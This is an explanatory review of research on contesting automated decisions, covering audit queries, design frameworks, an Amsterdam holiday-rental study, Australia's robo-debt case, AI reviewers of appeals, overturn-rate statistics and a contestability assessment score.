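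Stewart suggests a limit of 50 queries per decision, with 10 to 15 covering standard checks for characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. Stewart estimates that 50 queries would explore less than 1 per cent of the possibilities in a typical system with 10 to 50 inputs. A simple model would be much easier to copy. In the invented loan example, anyone who knew that the score was a weighted sum could work out the whole formula from three well-chosen queries. But it is also harder to justify keeping a simple formula from customers.

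The other worry is that people might game the system by learning which inputs to change without becoming more likely to repay a loan or do a job well. Huang and Grote add that already privileged people would find this easiest, so it could deepen inequality. Stewart replies that testers in the United States have sent landlords matched applications since 1968 to detect discrimination, without the gaming that critics predicted. The comparison is imperfect because testers are trying to expose unequal treatment and usually do not want to rent the flat. For fraud detection, where the main danger is that people learn to evade the system, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests.

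Deployers could cheat too, by having the system behave better in tests than in real decisions, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart proposes unannounced audits, and penalties for treating test queries differently.

### Justifications and other information

Tests and counterfactuals show how a system behaves, but not whether it ought to behave that way. Henin and Le Métayer (2021) propose a framework in which people contest decisions, and deployers justify them, by appealing to norms. Their interactive tool, Algocate, generates evidence for and against a decision. The framework could cover the delayed payments if the norms included one against penalising customers for the bank's own mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues find the idea sound but hard to put into practice, because someone has to write all the relevant norms in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments.

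Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics*, argue that to contest an AI diagnosis, a patient needs to know how the system uses data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how work is divided between the system and health professionals. A patient might learn that the system performs poorly for people like her, or that no doctor examined the scan independently, which a counterfactual about her own data would not show. This information is easier to provide than a full set of norms, but the patient must still argue why a weakness in the system matters in her case.

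### Whether contesting depends on explanation

*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports how 14 experts on AI regulation from European universities and public institutions saw the relationship between explanation and contestation. Several saw explanation as a precondition for contesting a decision, and one said that "contesting presupposes understanding". Another valued explanation mainly because it makes contesting easier. The paper's distinction between descriptive and normative explanations resembles Sarra's between the "how" and the "why", but normative explanations also cover the reasons for using the system at all.

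An explanation can also dissuade people from contesting a decision by persuading them that it was acceptable. This matters to public agencies, which one expert warned would be "submerged by requests and contestation" if they did everything properly. The evidence on how people react is mixed. Schmude and colleagues cite one study in which explanations alone did not prompt people to question the decision process, and another in which counterfactuals did.

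The experts also considered a system that the French welfare agency CAF uses to predict fraud, and advised a fictional woman it had flagged. One thought she "doesn't stand a chance", because the agency had chosen indicators that worked against people like her and she could do little to change them. Several experts doubted that individual explanations or appeals would achieve much until someone addressed the policy behind such a system. Some preferred collective challenges, such as class actions and campaigns by civil society groups, which can target the pattern of decisions. People who bring these challenges need to know how the system treats everyone, as well as why it flagged one person.

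## How systems are built to hear and act on a challenge

Even a person with a good case needs her challenge to reach someone who can change the decision. Researchers have proposed many ways to build this into AI systems, and Alfrink and colleagues (2022) combined them in a framework of five system features and six development practices. Because such frameworks rested mostly on theory, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked people who could face an AI decision what they would need to contest it, in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*.

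### Five features and six practices

Alfrink and colleagues searched for academic papers from 2016 to 2021 on contesting AI and designing for it, and followed citations to find more. They picked out passages describing something a designer could build or do, and grouped similar ones. Their sources include the work of Hirsch, Almada, Sarra and Lyons described earlier. The five features serve different people:

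| Feature | Whom it serves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers, who use them to limit what the system can do alone | A second system checks each decision and sends disagreements to a person |
| Interactive control | Mainly the deployer's staff | An employee overrides a result or adds missing context |
| Explanations | Mainly decision subjects | The deployer says how it reached a decision and why it considers the decision right |
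| Requests for human review | Decision subjects and people acting for them | A reviewer reconsiders the case |
| Tools for scrutiny | Decision subjects and outside groups | The deployer publishes how the system was built and how well it performs |

The six practices are mainly work for developers, and each belongs to a stage in the life of a system:

- **Planning:** Developers assess likely harms and make contestability a condition for accepting the system (ex-ante safeguards).
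- **Design and data collection:** Developers and affected people argue over how data should represent a person or event, without having to agree in the end (agonistic development).
- **Building and testing:** Developers check for bias and collect feedback while there is still time to act on it.
- **After release:** The deployer monitors results for unfairness and treats appeals as evidence of possible faults.
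- **Every stage:** Developers and deployers teach people what the system can and cannot do (risk mitigation).
- **Every stage:** Public agencies and civil society groups inspect the system from outside (third-party oversight).

Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that they worked from a small sample of papers, many of which contained untested proposals. They did not test their framework either, and it includes no guidance for designers on applying it. They also doubt that it suits systems that leave little time for a person to intervene, such as self-driving cars.

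### A warning about a holiday rental

Amsterdam designed a system to help its staff decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate. When a neighbour or rental platform reports an address, a model uses data on the residents, the building and earlier cases to estimate the probability of an illegal rental. An employee then investigates and decides. The city had not started using the system by January 2024.

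Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people in six countries who had rented out their homes. Each read a mock letter from their own city, which said it had found that their home was being rented illegally, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750, and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then read an information sheet about the system, which listed the factors that had raised their risk score. For example, the street had added 3.87 and the report's anonymity had added 2.5.

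All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of factors did not satisfy them. One complained that a probability "could be based on a thousand things" and asked what they had actually done wrong. The factors might explain why an employee should look at an address, but they are not evidence that anyone rented it out. A participant with a licence could produce it, but one who had never rented the home out would find that much harder to prove. Participants began to question the system itself mainly in this second situation.

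Most participants who knew little about AI did not see how they could use information about the model, while those with experience in AI fairness wanted to question how the developers had built it. One participant suggested starting with a diagram of the person's own case and putting the details at the end, which would suit both groups.

Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, who could deal with unclear cases, and many wanted that person to understand AI too. But they also thought it unfair to have to correct the system's mistakes themselves. One wanted employees to contest the result before sending a letter. Another suggested that the city first contact the person and discuss the reasons. If the system had made a mistake, the reviewer would stop it from flagging that person again. This combines a built-in safeguard (no warning goes out based only on a score) with interactive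 control for the staff.

Amsterdam also lets people scrutinize its algorithms through a public register, which describes them and has a feedback form. Its usefulness depends on people reading it, and a few participants said they would not have looked at the information sheet outside the interview. Every participant had at least a bachelor's degree, so people without one may need more help than these interviews suggest.

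### From notice to a changed decision

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed responses to an Australian government paper on AI ethics, which proposed contestability as a separate principle. Of the 116 published responses, 65 discussed contesting decisions or obtaining redress, and most of these envisaged the same steps that people use to challenge human decisions. Only four of the 65 came from community organisations, so the people most exposed to AI systems had little say.

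The first step is notice, because people cannot challenge a decision they have not heard about. Lyons and colleagues explain that best practice under Australian administrative law is to tell people that an adverse decision is likely and let them respond before it is made. The mock letter in the rental study came after the decision. It invited the recipient to phone with "an explanation for this violation", although she might dispute that there had been a violation.

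She then has to file her challenge. Respondents in Australia agreed that this should be easy and affordable, but none described in detail how it would work. Deployers may have reasons to make filing difficult. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research by Pi and colleagues on dozens of real disputes, in which operators restricted the channels for complaints, withheld information, blamed human staff or delayed.

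Once the deployer has accepted the challenge, the two sides need to exchange reasons. In an example from Diakopoulos, a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for her income. She might reply that the bank has the wrong figure for her debts, or that a fair-lending norm should override its lending policy. An employee who can only check figures can deal with the first reply but not the second.

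The reviewer therefore needs access to the reasons behind the decision and the authority to act on them, two conditions that Diakopoulos takes from Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025). Under Australian law, what a reviewer can do depends on the scope of the review. In a merits review, the reviewer re-examines the facts and can make a new decision. In a judicial review, a court considers only whether the process was lawful and, if it was not, can send the case back to the original decision-maker. A reviewer who sees only a score and can only confirm it cannot carry out either kind of review.

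Even a reviewer with full powers may simply accept the machine's decision. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) describes human oversight as an important but unreliable safeguard. Some Australian respondents worried about tired, complacent or biased reviewers, and National Australia Bank warned that a human might not decide the same case consistently. Almada proposes comparing how well human and automated procedures perform, which would at least show whether review improves decisions.

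If the challenge succeeds, the person needs a remedy. Changing the decision may not be enough if it has already cost her money, so many Australian respondents wanted deployers to reverse its effects or pay compensation. A few participants in the rental study wanted compensation for the time they would spend disproving a false accusation.

Finally, the deployer should find out whether the same fault has affected other people. It could correct the data, change the model or stop using the system. Retraining a model on successful appeals is risky because people who appeal may differ from those who do not, and the model could improve only for those who appeal.

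Australia's "robo-debt" system shows what happens without this last step. For four years, the government matched welfare payments against tax returns to detect supposed debts, and pressed people to prove they did not owe them. As Lyons and colleagues recount, a tribunal overturned some of these debts because of faults in the system itself, but the government kept using it. Many people never contested their debts. It took a class action for the government to concede that the system was unlawful and agree to refund payments.

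### Sharing the burden

Robo-debt supports the serious objection that relying on appeals makes individuals responsible for finding and fixing a deployer's mistakes. People with little time, money or knowledge are the least able to do this. An appeals process can also protect a bad system. Lyons and colleagues cite the AI Now Institute's finding that governments have resisted reform by claiming that ordinary appeals would correct any errors.

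One option is to let a representative challenge the decision for the person affected. Many participants in the rental study wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions for them and would know about similar cases. A representative makes it easier to appeal, but appealing each person's case separately could still leave the system unchanged.

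Collective challenges can target the system itself. Participants in the rental study mostly wanted to settle their own cases individually, but thought a group would have a better chance of contesting the algorithm. One said he would not try to discredit the algorithm if he were the only person he knew with a letter, but might join a consortium if others had received one too. Groups can pool money and evidence and keep up pressure for longer. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that public bodies could fund such groups, provided the groups remain independent of the body making the decisions.

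People can form a group only if they can find each other. Alfrink and colleagues therefore include a proposal to publish the outcomes of individual appeals, so that people can compare their treatment and notice a pattern. An anonymized list of overturned robo-debts could have shown others that their own debts were calculated with the same faulty method. The deployer still has a duty to look for errors itself, since robo-debt ran for years before a collective challenge ended it.

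### Whether an AI system may hear the appeal

Human review takes time, and a system that makes millions of decisions can produce many appeals. If people appeal 2 per cent of a million decisions and each review takes 20 minutes, the deployer needs about 6,700 hours of work, or roughly four full-time reviewers for a year. At the same rates, a platform that makes 100 million decisions would need more than 400. Human review is therefore practical for many decisions about loans and benefits, but much harder for decisions to delete posts.

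An AI reviewer would be cheaper than a human one. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) proposes systems that assess the grounds people give for a challenge and revise their own decision-making if the challenge succeeds. Computational argumentation represents claims and objections in a form that lets a program work out which claims withstand the objections. Almada suggests having a trusted third party's algorithm review the decision, which would also let the deployer keep its model secret.

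Sarra rejects automated appeals because he thinks a machine cannot give the "why" of a decision and so cannot take part in a meaningful exchange of reasons. Diakopoulos also opposes them, because he sees a challenge as an argument about facts and norms that AI systems "can't (and shouldn't) referee themselves". In his account, the system may defend its own decision, so it would be judging its own case if it also settled the dispute. An independent algorithm would avoid that problem, but it could repeat the original error if it had learned from similar data.

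Sarra's 2020 claim about what machines can do is now out of date. A current language model can read an applicant's letter, ask for missing documents, and write a reply that addresses her argument. It could recognise that a late payment caused by the bank should not count against her, which the scoring formula in the earlier example could not. It may still make mistakes, as human reviewers do.

Whether an AI reviewer should have the authority to decide is a separate question. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that people do not accept power as rightful merely because it produces good results. They also need "a credible second look", in which someone impartial reconsiders the decision by a set deadline and can correct it. If an AI reviewer made fewer mistakes than a human one, an applicant who wanted only the right answer would have good reason to choose it, but one who objected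 to a machine having power over her would not. The preference for human reviewers in the rental study mixes these two concerns. Participants thought that an AI reviewer could not change the result, but a deployer could give it the power to do so.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users complain about decisions such as removing a post. Platforms may not decide these complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Software can still sort complaints or draft replies. Yurrita and colleagues also suggest using software to support reviewers, but they add that a deployer may have to stop using an AI system if people cannot meaningfully contest its decisions.

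### Whether appeals make decisions seem fairer

Experiments on appeals have mostly measured whether people see a decision as fair, and the results conflict. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports a study that Yurrita Semperena and colleagues first published in 2023. The study used participants recruited online and varied whether a loan decision came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to appeal. Explanations made people feel better informed, and being able to appeal made the process seem fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

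A later study in the same thesis did find that human intervention made decisions seem fairer, but perceptions also depended on who the decision-makers were, what type of model they used and where the data came from. Yurrita Semperena concludes that human intervention should mean more than having a person make the final decision. These results suggest that a deployer cannot make a process seem fair just by announcing that a human is involved.

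In an online experiment, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several ways for Facebook users to appeal against automated content moderation. Users didn't see the decision as fairer with any of the appeal designs than with no appeal. Besides objecting to the individual decision, some users questioned the purpose of moderation or the use of automation. They can't pursue those objections through an appeal form that covers only whether a post broke the rules.

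None of these studies shows whether appeals correct wrong decisions. A polite reviewer with no power to change results might still make a process seem fairer, and a strict but accurate one might correct errors while making the process seem less fair.

### What overturn rates leave out

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. A high reversal rate shows that many of the people who appealed had good reason to, but it does not give the error rate for all decisions. Users can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform, although its rulings do not bind the platform.

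Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and is wrong about 1,000 of them, an error rate of 10 per cent. Of the 1,000 authors it wronged, 200 appeal, and so do 200 of the other 9,000. If the reviewers get every case right, they overturn half the decisions they see, five times the true error rate. Now suppose most of the wronged authors expect no reply, so only 20 of them appeal, along with 380 of the others. The overturn rate falls to 5 per cent, half the true error rate, although the platform has made the same mistakes.

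The second case is realistic, since some people in Myers West's survey never appealed because they expected no reply. Overturn rates leave out decisions that nobody appealed. To estimate the error rate for everyone, a deployer would have to draw a random sample of all its decisions, challenged or not, and have independent reviewers decide them afresh.

### Scoring a system for contestability

Another way to judge a system is to examine its design. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* proposes a Contestability Assessment Score, which runs from 0 to 1. An assessor rates eight properties with a questionnaire, divides each rating by its maximum, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

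| Property | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explainability of the model | 0.30 |
| Who can contest | 0.12 |
| Traceability of decisions | 0.12 |
| Safeguards against retaliation or harm | 0.12 |
| Whether the system changes after challenges | 0.10 |
| Audits | 0.10 |
| Ease of contesting | 0.07 |
| Quality of explanations, as users rate it | 0.07 |

The paper applies the score to an illustrative system that helps radiologists diagnose chest X-rays. Clinicians can challenge its results, but patients have no formal way to appeal. The system still scores 0.551. It receives half marks for who can contest. Its safeguards receive full marks, although the paper calls them minimal, because that property can score only 0 or 1.

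Under these weights, a system could also score 0.59 with no marks for who can contest, ease of contesting, safeguards or changing after challenges, as long as it got full marks on everything else. It would score higher than the radiology system even though nobody could contest its decisions. The score is more useful as a checklist, because a hospital can see from the separate ratings that its patients cannot appeal.

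The paper acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. The score also measures what a system offers rather than what happens to the people who use it. The paper's formal definition of contestability includes how often challenges succeed for the group with the lowest success rate, but the score leaves this out.
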